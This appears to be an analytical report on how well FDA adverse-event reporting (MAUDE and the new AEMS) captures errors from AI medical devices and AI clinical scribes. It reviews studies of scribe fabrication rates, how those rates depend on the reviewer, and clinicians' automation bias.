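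For a scribe, an investigator would have to establish that the software wrote the false entry, that the entry changed a decision and that the decision harmed the patient. A recording of the visit could settle the first point more conclusively than is possible with many physical devices. Without one, the vendor can suggest that the doctor added the entry, or that the patient mentioned an allergy and later forgot doing so. The link between the entry and the harm would often be uncertain too. A seriously ill patient who spent four extra days in hospital after a change of antibiotic might have needed them on any antibiotic.

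### What AEMS changes

The FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, or AEMS, in March 2026 to replace MAUDE and the agency's other reporting databases. The seven old databases together received about six million reports a year and cost roughly $37 million a year to run. The FDA expects to save about $120 million over five years. It plans to publish reports in real time and let people search them through a single dashboard.

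Searching device reports should become easier. MAUDE covers only the previous ten years and returns at most 500 records per search (Boldrick and Fitzgerald, 2026, *A Medical Device Manufacturer’s First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring*). Many of the fields shown in its records can't be searched. A better tool might let an analyst find every report that mentions a particular scribe and notice, for example, that three hospitals had described the same invented drug.

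It is unclear whether device reports have moved to AEMS yet. The FDA aimed to move them by the end of May 2026, and that month Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) still expected the agency to add device data "in the near future". On 4 June, a consultant wrote in *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Chen, 2026) that the move was complete. But in late July, the FDA's page for MAUDE downloads still said that the data "will become available" in AEMS during 2026. The FDA's page is the better authority, so the move had probably not finished by then, and the agency does not appear to have announced its completion since.

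AEMS does not change who must report or when. It publishes reports in real time only once they reach the FDA, so a report that a manufacturer files nine months late will still appear on the dashboard nine months late. AEMS also does not include how many times people used a device. Chen notes that visitors must first accept a disclaimer that AEMS data alone cannot establish event rates or compare them between products.

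Faster publication also has a drawback, because the public will see reports before anyone has checked them. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, warned that adverse event reporting "should not be a crowdsourcing proposition". A widely shared story about one bizarre scribe note could prompt many more reports, and a live dashboard would show the increase but not whether the product had got worse.

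### A hazard that reports helped to document

Despite these weaknesses, passive reports can reveal dangers that a single hospital would probably miss. Everhart and colleagues acknowledge that MAUDE often informs the FDA's safety actions. A single well-documented report can show that a type of failure is possible, even if no one knows how often the device is used.

Defibrillator leads, the wires that carry a shock from an implanted defibrillator to the heart, are a good example. Calcium can build up on a lead and raise its impedance, or resistance to electric current, which may weaken the shock. For *High shocking and pacing impedances due to defibrillation lead calcification*, researchers searched MAUDE reports from 2008 to May 2019 for words such as "calcified" in connection with the Endotak Reliance family of leads, and ran the same searches for four other families. From the matching reports,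 they collected the signs of failure, the dates and the results of the manufacturers' examinations of returned leads.

This was possible because the fault had a distinctive name that people were likely to use in a report, and because it produced abnormal electrical measurements that gave doctors a reason to suspect the lead. The manufacturer could also examine the lead after its removal and find the calcium.

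Passive reports could reveal some scribe failures. If an update made a scribe insert the same unusual drug into notes at several hospitals, doctors would probably notice, and an analyst could search the reports for the drug's name. The vendor could then check the recordings, if it had kept them. If a scribe instead recorded a normal reflex test that never took place, the analyst would have no distinctive word to search for, even if a doctor did report the error.

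## What the reporting record shows for AI devices already regulated

Many AI products are already regulated as medical devices, as critics want scribes to be. The FDA has authorised well over a thousand devices that use AI, and their manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. Most of these devices analyse medical images and almost none write text, so they are an imperfect comparison for scribes. But like scribes, they can produce wrong answers that look just like right ones. If the reporting system seldom picks up such errors in imaging software, it will probably not do much better with scribes.

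### About one device in twenty has a report

One study covered 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. In November 2024 the researchers searched MAUDE and the FDA's recall database for each device's clearance number. They found 489 reports about 36 of the devices (5.2%). Of these, 458 described malfunctions, 30 injuries and one a death.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, got a similar result with a different method. They searched MAUDE by device and manufacturer name for 903 devices authorised by August 2024 and found reports on 52 (5.8%). Neither study had data on how often the devices were used, and some had not been on sale for long, so a device without reports is not necessarily safe.

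Recalls are a partial check on reporting, because a manufacturer that corrects or withdraws a device has accepted that something was wrong with it. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 43 devices, 29 of which had no report in MAUDE. For 22 of them, they also found no safety notice in any of 18 European countries. In the 691-device study, 26 of the 40 recalled devices had no report, which is nearly the same proportion, though the two samples overlap heavily.

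Some of these gaps may come from failed matches between names or numbers, and a recall can follow a fault that nobody had a duty to report. Even so, a hospital searching MAUDE would have found no reports for roughly two-thirds of the recalled devices. The reports that did exist were informative, because in the 691-device study manufacturers had recalled 14 of the 36 devices with reports (39%), compared with 4% of the rest.

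### A few products account for most reports

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at the reports. Its abstract refers to about 950 devices, but the analysis covers 823 that the FDA cleared from 2010 to 2023. The researchers linked the FDA's clearance files to its device reports, using a commercial database to help identify software products, and found 943 reports.

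Most of the 943 reports concern two products. A bioMérieux system that identifies microorganisms grown from patients' samples accounts for 319 (34%), and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor for 275 (29%). The paper says that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but its table contradicts this. The four product codes with the most reports, each of which covers a type of device, account for 776 (82%).

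These products are not necessarily the most dangerous. Babic and colleagues point out that nobody knows how often people used them, and that their manufacturers may be more careful about reporting. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, a later count by the medical AI consultancy Hardian Health, supports the second possibility. The maker of RayStation, which plans radiotherapy, had reported more than 90 small issues itself. HeartFlow, whose software simulates blood flow in the heart's arteries, regularly reviews its own results and reports possible false negatives to the FDA.

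These companies have many reports on record partly because they looked for errors, and a competitor that never checked its results could have none. A reporting duty would put careful scribe vendors at the same disadvantage.

The studies also disagree about how many reports there are. Babic and colleagues found almost twice as many as the 691-device study, although both used MAUDE and the FDA's list of AI devices. The additional devices may explain some of the difference, but the method of linking devices to reports probably matters too. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) describes how laborious this work is. Most regulators' databases do not mark which devices use AI, and a product's name can differ between countries. The researchers, two of whom work for Hardian Health, had to screen reports by hand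 because automated language tools were not accurate enough. An analyst looking for scribe reports would face the same difficulty unless regulators gave scribes their own code.

### Whether the AI was at fault

A report about an AI device may describe a problem unrelated to its AI, such as a broken cable or an expired test strip. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) reviewed 429 reports and classified 108 (25%) as possibly related to the AI. Another 148 (34%) did not contain enough information to tell. The share of possibly AI-related reports could therefore be anywhere from 25% to about 60%.

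Other counts suggest a smaller share, though they measure different things. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an analysis of 266 safety events reported to the FDA over six years. Of these, 82% involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed, and 11% involved problems with the device, including its algorithm. A more recent Reuters tally covers 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 on products in the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming, according to iTiger's *AI Integration in Hospitals Brings Risks of Surgical Errors and Misidentified Organs*. People who didn't suspect the software would not have mentioned it in their reports, so this figure could easily be too low.

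Only 4% of the events in the Macquarie analysis, or about 11, were near misses in which a user recognised the danger and intervened. A doctor who deletes an invented drug from a scribe's draft note intervenes in a similar way. If scribe events follow the same pattern, the reporting system would contain few reports of such corrections, even though doctors are best placed to describe the errors they catch.

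Babic and colleagues found that reports on AI devices were missing more information than device reports in general, which makes it harder to work out what happened.

| Field | Missing in AI device reports | Missing in device reports overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 65% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
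| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 65% in the second row comes from the paper's counts (610 of 943 reports), while its text gives 73%. The manufacturers sometimes tried to get the missing information. DarioHealth wrote in one case that the user had refused to help its staff investigate, and in another that nobody had answered its messages.

A missing date matters for software because the date can show which version was in use. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review of evidence on the safety of medical AI, cites a finding that 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had gone through software updates. A report that a scribe invented an allergy "last spring" might not let the vendor identify the version responsible.

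Even a large rise in reports may not show whether AI is to blame. A Reuters special report, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, describes a navigation system for sinus surgery made by Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson. The FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports about the system in its first three years or so on the market. After the company added AI in 2021, the number rose to at least 100. A lawsuit alleges that Acclarent rushed the new version to market and aimed for only 80% accuracy, according to Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026). The increase is a good reason to investigate, but more surgeons may have been using the system, and some of the reports may describe faults unrelated to AI.

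### Why a wrong answer is seldom a malfunction

Babic and colleagues argue that the FDA's malfunction category works badly for AI devices, because they can give a wrong answer while performing as intended. The category works reasonably well for a pump that stops.

The FDA's reporting form covers one event at a time, but checking whether a program's probabilities are reliable requires comparing many predictions with what happened to the patients. If a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the program may still have worked perfectly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly unreliable, but no single patient's case would show this.

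Even when a report exists, its category can mislead. Both deaths in the dataset were of people who used DarioHealth's glucose monitor. The company learned that one death was unrelated to the device, and the other user's husband gave no indication that the device was involved. The database also recorded an injury when a HeartFlow analysis missed a patient's heart problem, but the company investigated and blamed a human analyst, not the software. Babic and colleagues add that many problems are never reported because users work around them. A doctor who finds a tool unhelpful may ignore it, and one who stops trusting a scribe may go back to typing.

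Their argument needs some qualification, because the database does contain reports of wrong answers. Most of the reports about the bioMérieux system describe misidentified microorganisms, and the database records all but three of its 319 reports as malfunctions. Regulators' shared problem codes also include one for faulty output, and Ren and colleagues found output problems recorded for 26 of their 903 devices in MAUDE or the European safety notices. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common reason for recalls in a study of 950 AI devices, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

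The reporting system can record a wrong answer if someone recognises it and considers it reportable. In June 2025, for example, the FDA received a report that Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound scans, had misidentified fetal body parts. According to the report, no patient was harmed. The error resembles a substitution in a clinical note, since the software attached the wrong name to something real. But a person using the ultrasound software can see the image and its label together, while a doctor reading a draft note usually has only the text and a memory of the visit.

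In one respect, scribe errors fit the malfunction category better than the predictions in Babic and colleagues' example. If a note lists a penicillin allergy that nobody mentioned, a single recording of the visit is enough to prove the note wrong. However, a vendor could state in its labelling that drafts can contain errors and that a clinician must correct them. It could then argue that an occasional fabrication is within the product's expected performance, though the FDA might not accept this.

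A change in the error rate would be harder still to report. Suppose an update doubles a scribe's fabrications from one in 1,000 notes to two in 1,000. A doctor who writes 400 notes a month and catches every error would see one about every five weeks instead of every ten. Few people would notice that change, and it would be hard to describe on a form about a single patient. The vendor could easily measure it by checking a large enough sample of notes from before and after the update.

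Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should send the FDA quarterly updates on their devices' performance and on changes to the training data or conditions of use. Quarterly updates would suit scribes better than individual reports, provided that the vendor had checked some notes. In August 2026, the FDA asked for views on monitoring generative AI devices after sale, but it has not required quarterly updates for them.

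### The 244 devices with no reports

The consultancy Hardian Health combined the FDA's list of AI devices with its own regulatory database, which includes MAUDE and recall records, to look for stand-alone AI software. It found ten product codes, covering 244 authorised devices, with no adverse event reports or recalls in the United States. The devices include software that flags urgent scans, looks for signs of cancer or detects fractures. Eighteen of the devices detect lesions during endoscopy and two help pathologists read slides, although Hardian Health describes them all as radiology products.

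The count of zero reports is also doubtful for the largest group. Hardian Health lists 83 devices under the code for software that flags urgent scans and says that none has a report, but the table in Babic and colleagues' paper shows two reports under that code, one of a malfunction and one of an injury. Excluding this group still leaves 161 devices with no apparent reports. Hardian Health also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it invites readers who want to improve their reporting to get in touch.

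The consultancy considers three explanations, the first being that nobody uses the devices. It thinks this is unlikely because American radiologists have adopted AI quickly, but it gives no usage figures for these products. Some of the 244 probably have few or no customers, since a company can obtain clearance for a product that then sells badly, but it is much less likely that this is true of all of them.

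The second explanation, that the devices never fail, is very hard to believe. If doctors used only 50 of the 244, and each analysed 10,000 scans a year with 95% accuracy, they would produce 25,000 wrong results a year. Most might do no harm because a radiologist also looks at the scan, but it would be remarkable if none were dangerous.

Hardian Health favours the third explanation, that neither manufacturers nor users report the failures. It offers little direct evidence, saying only that any radiologist will admit to having seen AI make a mistake, and it bets that few have told the FDA. But the explanation fits what surveys show about underreporting of device problems generally, and it depends less on luck than the other two.

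Radiologists and manufacturers may also know about many wrong results but think that they don't qualify for reporting, a possibility the consultancy does not treat separately. A company that obtained clearance for software with a stated accuracy of 95% may regard the other 5% as normal performance. Hardian Health asks whether reporting a missed cancer should be mandatory, given the harm it could do. It may well be mandatory if the software contributed to a serious injury, but someone would have to establish that the radiologist would otherwise have found the cancer. The lack of reports about these devices probably reflects both failures that people kept to themselves and failures that they never thought of as reportable.

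AI radiology software has generated almost no reports, even though a radiologist can compare its answer with the scan on the screen. To check a scribe's note in the same way, a doctor would need the recording, which the scribe may not have kept. But far more clinicians use scribes, so scribes might still produce more reports than radiology software has.

### Device reports about scribes

A search of news coverage found no device report that names an AI scribe. The search did not cover MAUDE, AEMS, Australia's public database of adverse events, or the UK's Yellow Card scheme, so such reports may exist. Hardian Health's tables of AI product codes do not include one for scribes.

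An absence of reports would not be surprising, since many scribes are not legally devices and their vendors have no duty to file. Some vendors may also treat their products as exempt when they are not. According to Yesil (2026), in *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules*, Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration examined 12 scribes and found that eight had functions that met the definition of a medical device. None of the suppliers had registered its product as one. A researcher who started from the register, as most studies of AI devices started from the FDA's list, would have missed these scribes.

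*AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (Kale et al., 2024) describes a plan to search American, British and Australian records for reports about any AI medical device. Kale and colleagues expected to finish by August 2024, but the results do not appear to have been published. Before they began, they predicted that reporting of indirect harms would be especially low. Nearly all the harm a scribe could do is indirect, because a false entry hurts a patient only after a clinician acts on it.

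## How often scribes fabricate, and why the counts disagree

Device reports can't show how often scribes fabricate, so researchers have to compare notes with consultations. Their results vary widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some language models probably fabricate more than others, but researchers also count different things and define errors differently, and those choices can change the result more than the choice of scribe does.

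### Three scribes and 142 consultations

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial scribes the same 142 consultations. Fifty-seven were mock British GP appointments between real clinicians and actors, and 45 were simulated American outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40 and, in 30 of them, planted details that scribes tend to get wrong. Scribes B and C listened to recordings. Scribe A received transcripts and wrote two notes for each, in different formats, which brought the total to 565 notes.

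An AI model then read every note twelve times. On each of the first eleven passes it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and on the twelfth it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two AI models from different companies tried to refute each of these, and a third decided when they disagreed. This left 618 errors, about one in ten of those pursued.

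The 618 verified findings came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). There were fewer errors than findings because several passes often picked up the same error. Fox and colleagues estimate that the notes contained about 265 distinct errors.

Verified errors appeared in 21.3% of Scribe A's notes, 40.4% of Scribe B's and 42.3% of Scribe C's. The researchers warn against reading these figures as a ranking, partly because Scribe A started from a transcript, while the other two had to recognise speech.

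### How many of the errors were fabrications

| Type of error | Findings | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 207 | 33.5% | An ECG that reception still had to book appears as already done |
| Addition | 181 | 29.3% | The note supplies a name for a patient whose name is inaudible |
| Omission | 143 | 23.1% | The doctor tells the patient it is probably gastroenteritis, and the note gives no diagnosis |
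| Irrelevant or misplaced text | 46 | 7.4% | A fact appears under the wrong heading |
| Unclassified | 41 | 6.6% | |

Additions are the closest match to fabrications, but some of the wrong output also describes things that never happened, like the ECG. Fabrications therefore probably made up more than 29% of the findings.

Fox and colleagues do not report the share of notes that contained a fabrication, but based on their figures it must be between 4.1% and 31.3%. The lower limit comes from 23 notes in which the only verified errors were invented names or sexes.

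Some of the fabrications could have been dangerous. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed that entry might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Others were absurd. A patient who gave his name as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman", and Scribe C named another patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

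The scribes had no patient records, so unlike many scribes in clinics, they could not look up a name or sex. When the researchers excluded invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error fell to 24.8%. The share could be higher or lower for scribes linked to records, since a record might not prevent all of these errors, or might prevent others too.

### Physical examinations during telephone calls

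Scribes B and C wrote physical examinations into notes of telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but could not. Scribe C's note still contained a physical examination section describing the patient's rash.

The scribes had recorded the patient's description of a rash as the clinician's observation. The clinician had not seen the rash, though the description may have been accurate.

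Fox and colleagues verified 42 findings of this kind in ten consultations, representing about 13 distinct errors. An AI model graded all 42 as critical, meaning they could plausibly change a patient's care. The researchers could not calculate a rate because they did not know how many of the other consultations were remote.

### How the review instruction changed the count

The researchers also tested their own method by having the harsher of the two reviewing models judge 1,295 possible errors from 115 of the notes again under a new instruction. The original instruction was to reject a possible error if the note could be defended at all, for example as a paraphrase, a normal documentation habit or a justified inference, or if the model was unsure. The new instruction was to decide whether a reasonable reviewer would want the entry corrected, even if the problem was minor or arguable. The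 model, notes and transcripts stayed the same.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates accepted as errors | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher model | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Gentler model | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to break ties | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Harsher model | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The "lenient" reviewer accepted proposed errors more easily, so it judged the scribes much more harshly. Switching from the strict instruction to the lenient one raised the share of notes with an error from about a quarter to nearly all. Even under the same strict instruction, using another company's model doubled the share of notes with an error.

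Identifying fabrications depends less on the reviewer's judgement than identifying most other errors, because the reviewer can check whether a fact is in the transcript. Across the full set of notes, the strict reviewers accepted 24.6% of candidate fabrications but only 6.1% of candidate omissions. In the sample, though, the lenient reviewer counted at least twice as many errors as the strict reviewers for every type with enough examples to measure. The strict reviewers accepted at most 30.8% of the candidates of any such type, while the lenient reviewer accepted at least 63.0%.

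The instruction also affected how the products compared. Under the strict instruction, reviewers accepted a share of candidates 4.5 times as large for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the lenient one, the share was only 1.2 times as large, and Scribes B and C swapped places in the ranking. A hospital choosing between B and C could pick a different one depending on how it worded its instructions to reviewers.

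Clinicians seem to apply a standard closer to the lenient one. A physician co-author upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. They also judged 13 candidates that the AI reviewers had rated important but rejected. They weren't told which items had been rejected, and they called all 13 genuine errors. This suggests that 31.3% is too low. But the two clinicians called 45 of 46 items genuine, so they may have tended to agree with whatever they were shown.

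### What limits the count

The consultations were all mock, simulated or scripted, and the overall share of notes with an error depended heavily on the mix the researchers used. The share was 43.4% for the mock GP appointments but 13.5% for ten scenarios that an author wrote without knowing about the planted details.

The researchers do not name the products, so nobody else can check the figures for a particular scribe. They also could not find out which software versions they had tested. They generated most of the notes in August 2026 and the rest in June, and the vendors may have changed the software since.

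Clinicians checked only 33 of the 618 verified findings. Nobody checked the 7,780 candidates that the first AI model filtered out as unimportant, or measured how many errors it had missed altogether. The researchers ran the full process once, so they do not know how much the result would vary between runs.

All this work took place at Composo, a company that evaluates AI. It does not sell the scribes, but it benefits if buyers conclude that scribes need careful evaluation. However, the team published its instructions, its findings and the transcript evidence for each finding, so others can repeat the method on any scribe they choose.

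### Lower rates from other studies

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used mock GP consultations from the same collection as the 57 in Fox and colleagues' study. They tried 18 set-ups, mostly different ways of instructing GPT-4 to write notes, on 25 transcripts each. Two doctors compared every sentence of the 450 notes with the transcript, and a senior clinician resolved disagreements.

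The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. They classified 82 of these as fabricated, so the fabrication rate in the narrower sense was 0.63% of sentences. Another 56 were negations that contradicted the conversation, and the rest distorted the context or the cause of something.

The study also reports that 3.45% of sentences were omissions, but this is a share of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, not of those in the notes. There were 1,712 omissions, nine times the number of hallucinations, although the two percentages make them look only a little over twice as common. The hallucinations were more often serious, though. The doctors thought 44% of them could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, compared with 17% of the omissions.

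Asgari and six colleagues all worked for Tortus AI, a London company, and used the prompts from its existing product as their baseline. They stress their two best set-ups, which produced one and two major hallucinations in 25 notes. Choosing the best of 18 attempts after seeing the results tends to make them look better than they are, so those figures need to be checked on new consultations.

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, got a much higher figure from two commercial scribes. Medical residents and researchers acted out 11 scripts adapted from real outpatient visits. The residents then checked the scribes' 44 drafts and found 127 errors, with at least one in 31 drafts (70%).

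Of the 127 errors, 88 were omissions and only 10 were additions, so at most 10 of the 44 drafts (23%) could have contained an addition. The headline rate of 70% is therefore a poor measure of fabrication. The researchers worked at or with MedStar Health and included Raj Ratwani, the critic of incident reporting.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at the University of California, Davis rated 356 drafts of notes on their own patients in live clinics and reported hallucinations in 41 (11.5%). In nine drafts (2.5%), they thought the hallucination could cause serious or imminent harm if nobody corrected it. With so few cases, the true rate of these potentially harmful drafts could plausibly be from about 1.3% to 4.7%. The physicians were volunteers who relied partly on memory, and most rated fewer notes than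 the researchers had asked for.

### Errors in notes that people write

A scribe's error rate means little without a comparison with clinicians' own notes. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) compared the two using recordings of 97 real visits. For each visit, Suki's AI scribe wrote one note, and a specialist who had not been there wrote another from the recording. Two reviewers read both notes without knowing which was which and identified hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians'.

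Physicians who could replay the recording probably did not invent something in one note out of five. The reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about hallucinated content, and some may have answered yes for ordinary mistakes. The gap of 11 percentage points is more informative than either rate because the same reviewers judged both sets of notes.

The comparison is still not quite the one a hospital needs. A doctor in a busy clinic writes from memory and may make more mistakes than a specialist with a recording, but that doctor has also seen the patient. Just five physicians, one per specialty, wrote all the comparison notes, and Suki's own researchers took part in the study.

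Other comparisons of scribes' notes with clinicians' are weaker. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions in each human-written note. The AI-generated notes in their own study averaged 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omissions, but different people counted the errors in the two sets of notes, using different rules. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* scored 18 pairs of notes and rated the clinicians' slightly more accurate (4.83 against 4.67 out of 5), though it gave the scribe the higher score overall. None of the six real-world evaluations that Ekstrom examined made a structured comparison between scribes' notes and human ones.

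### Two vendors, two results each

Two vendor studies from 2026 also show how the review standard affects hallucination rates. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), from the clinical documentation software company Augnito, used an AI model to check notes written from 100 transcripts. When the model rejected anything the transcript did not explicitly state, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. When it accepted reasonable medical inferences and could consult a medical knowledge base, the rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human reviewers found.

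The strict version wrongly flagged some details as hallucinations, such as "lisinopril" when the patient had used the drug's brand name, Zestril. But the second version is too lenient in places. One note suggested considering a specialist referral if symptoms persisted. The doctor hadn't said this, but the model didn't flag it because guidelines recommend it. An invented neurology referral, which KFF Health News gives as a typical fabrication, might go unflagged for the same reason.

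The model also accepted "alert, in no acute distress", although nobody had said it during the visit. This rule therefore allows some of the plausible inventions that passive reporting is most likely to miss. The close match with human reviewers doesn't prove that it works either, because two reviewers can report similar averages while objecting to different sentences.

The other study, by Bergman and colleagues, compared one vendor's scribe with clinicians in 385 paired consultations. According to Fox and colleagues, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the scribe's notes, while clinicians without its help found them in 6.2% of the same notes. Either the clinicians missed many errors or the automated reviewer raised many false alarms, and the rates alone are not enough to tell which.

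| Study | What the rate counts | Result | Reviewer | Setting | Sponsor or employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Notes with any verified error | 31.3%; fabrications in at least 4.1% | AI models, with a few clinician checks | Mock, simulated and scripted visits | Composo (AI evaluation) |
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences in notes | 1.47% hallucinated, 0.63% fabricated | Two doctors, with a senior clinician for disputes | Mock GP visits | Tortus AI |
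| Biro and colleagues | Notes with any error | 70%; additions in at most 23% | Residents who had read the scripts aloud | Scripts from real visits | MedStar Health |
| Taylor and colleagues | Notes with a hallucination | 11.5% | The physicians who saw the patients | Live clinics | University of California, Davis |
| Palm and colleagues | Notes with a hallucination | 31%, against 20% for physicians | Two blinded clinicians | Recordings of real visits | Suki (scribe vendor) |
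| Vachhani and colleagues | Apparently the claims in each note | 35.2% or 9.1% | AI model under two rules | Anonymised transcripts | Augnito (documentation vendor) |
| Bergman and colleagues | Notes with an error | 24.4% or 6.2% | Automated reviewer or clinicians | Simulated visits | Scribe vendor |

Probably at least several drafts in every hundred contain a fabrication, and possibly as many as 30 do. Dangerous fabrications are rarer, appearing in perhaps a few of every hundred drafts, though that estimate rests mainly on nine notes from one health system. All these figures describe drafts that clinicians have not yet corrected, so they don't measure how often fabrications affect care.

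### From sentences to notes

A rate of 1.47% sounds far better than 31.3%, but the first counts sentences and the second counts notes. If every sentence has the same chance *p* of containing a hallucination, and the sentences are independent, then for a note of *n* sentences:

chance of at least one hallucination = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Asgari and colleagues' notes averaged about 29 sentences. When *p* is 0.0147, the formula gives 1 − 0.9853^29, or about 35% of notes. For the narrower category of fabrications, *p* is 0.0063 and the result is about 17%.

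These results are probably too high, because errors tend to cluster. A scribe that invents a physical examination may write four false sentences about it, and a poor recording can cause errors in half a note. The table shows how many of the 450 notes would be affected if the same 191 hallucinated sentences were distributed differently among them.

| Pattern | Notes affected | Share of notes |
|---|---|---|
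| One in each affected note | 191 | 42% |
| Independent, as in the formula | About 157 | 35% |
| Three in each affected note | About 64 | 14% |
| Five in each affected note | About 38 | 8% |

The study shows clear signs that hallucinations cluster by set-up. One set-up produced 9 hallucinations in 25 notes. Another, in which GPT-4 first broke the transcript down into a list of facts, produced 54 in the same number of notes, or 28% of all the hallucinations in the study. The average of 1.47% therefore describes neither set-up well.

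Studies that counted errors by note can be used to check whether errors fall independently across notes. Biro and colleagues found an average of 2.9 errors per note. If those errors had fallen independently, about 94% of the notes would have contained at least one, but only 70% did. Fox and colleagues estimated that there were 265 distinct errors in 565 notes. The same calculation predicts that 37% of those notes would contain at least one error, and 31.3% did. Using all 618 findings, including duplicates, would raise the prediction to 67%.

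Measuring fabrications per sentence also makes wordier scribes look safer. If a vendor made its scribe write twice as many sentences, and all the extra ones were true, the rate would halve but patients' notes would contain the same number of fabrications.

### What to settle before counting begins

A surveillance programme needs to count fabrications the same way every month and at every hospital so that its rates can be compared. The share of notes with at least one fabrication is probably the best main measure, because clinicians sign whole notes and other doctors rely on them. Also reporting the number of distinct fabrications would show whether they cluster in a few notes. The programme also has to decide whether to count fabrications in drafts, which would measure what the software produces, or in signed notes, which would measure what reaches the record.

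The programme then needs a definition of fabrication, with worked examples of the hard cases. These should show whether to count a referral that guidelines recommend but nobody mentioned, or the phrase "in no acute distress". The sample note in Vachhani and colleagues' paper records a "15 pack-year history" of smoking, but the patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years, so the figure is right only if he smoked a pack a day. Reviewers who have to decide such cases as they go will decide them differently. For omissions, the programme must also decide whether a fact in the wrong section counts as missing. In a quarter of the rejected omissions that Fox and colleagues audited, the fact was elsewhere in the note.

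The reviewers' instructions, the evidence they see and who settles disagreements all need to stay fixed. If an AI model does the reviewing, replacing it can change the measured fabrication rate as much as replacing the scribe. One safeguard would be to keep a few hundred old notes and review them again whenever the instructions, the model or the staff change. Since the notes are the same, any change in their rate comes from the reviewing.

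Fabrication rates also depend on the mix of consultations. A hospital that opens more telephone clinics could see more invented examinations even if the software hasn't changed, so it should report rates separately for each type of visit. It should also record which version of the scribe wrote each note and whether the scribe had access to the patient's record.

Finally, the reviewers should judge some notes that clinicians wrote without a scribe, using the same rules and without knowing which notes are which. If they find fabrications in 12% of the scribe's notes and 10% of the clinicians', the scribe may be adding little risk, or the reviewers may be counting too much as fabrication. If the figures are 12% and 1%, the hospital has a problem with its scribe.

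## Who notices a fabricated entry, and what is known about harm

Audits have found fabrications in anywhere from a few percent to almost a third of drafts, but a fabrication harms nobody if the clinician deletes it before signing. The case for leaving scribes outside device law depends on clinicians doing so. Several research teams have counted the errors scribes make, but hardly anyone has counted how many of those errors clinicians miss.

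### Why a fluent false sentence is hard to spot

Some errors are easy to spot. In a Dutch-language cardiology clinic, a scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into *plantenzorg* ("plant care"), and nebivolol, a heart drug, into a remark that the patient reported no fun. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that the clinic also caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft, after a patient had described their cancer history. That line is well formed and would be correct in an oncologist's letter, so a reader has to think about this particular visit to see that it is wrong.

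Misattributed statements cause the same difficulty. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, gives the example of a clinician's question recorded as a symptom the patient reported. The note still reads naturally, and the review suggests that text that looks like a clinician's own work may discourage close checking. Habit probably makes errors even harder to notice, because a doctor who tests reflexes in most visits for back pain may honestly remember testing them in a visit where they did not.

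Over-reliance on software, or automation bias, can be strong. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the October 2026 review that covers the experiment, describes it as plausible that fluent AI text makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

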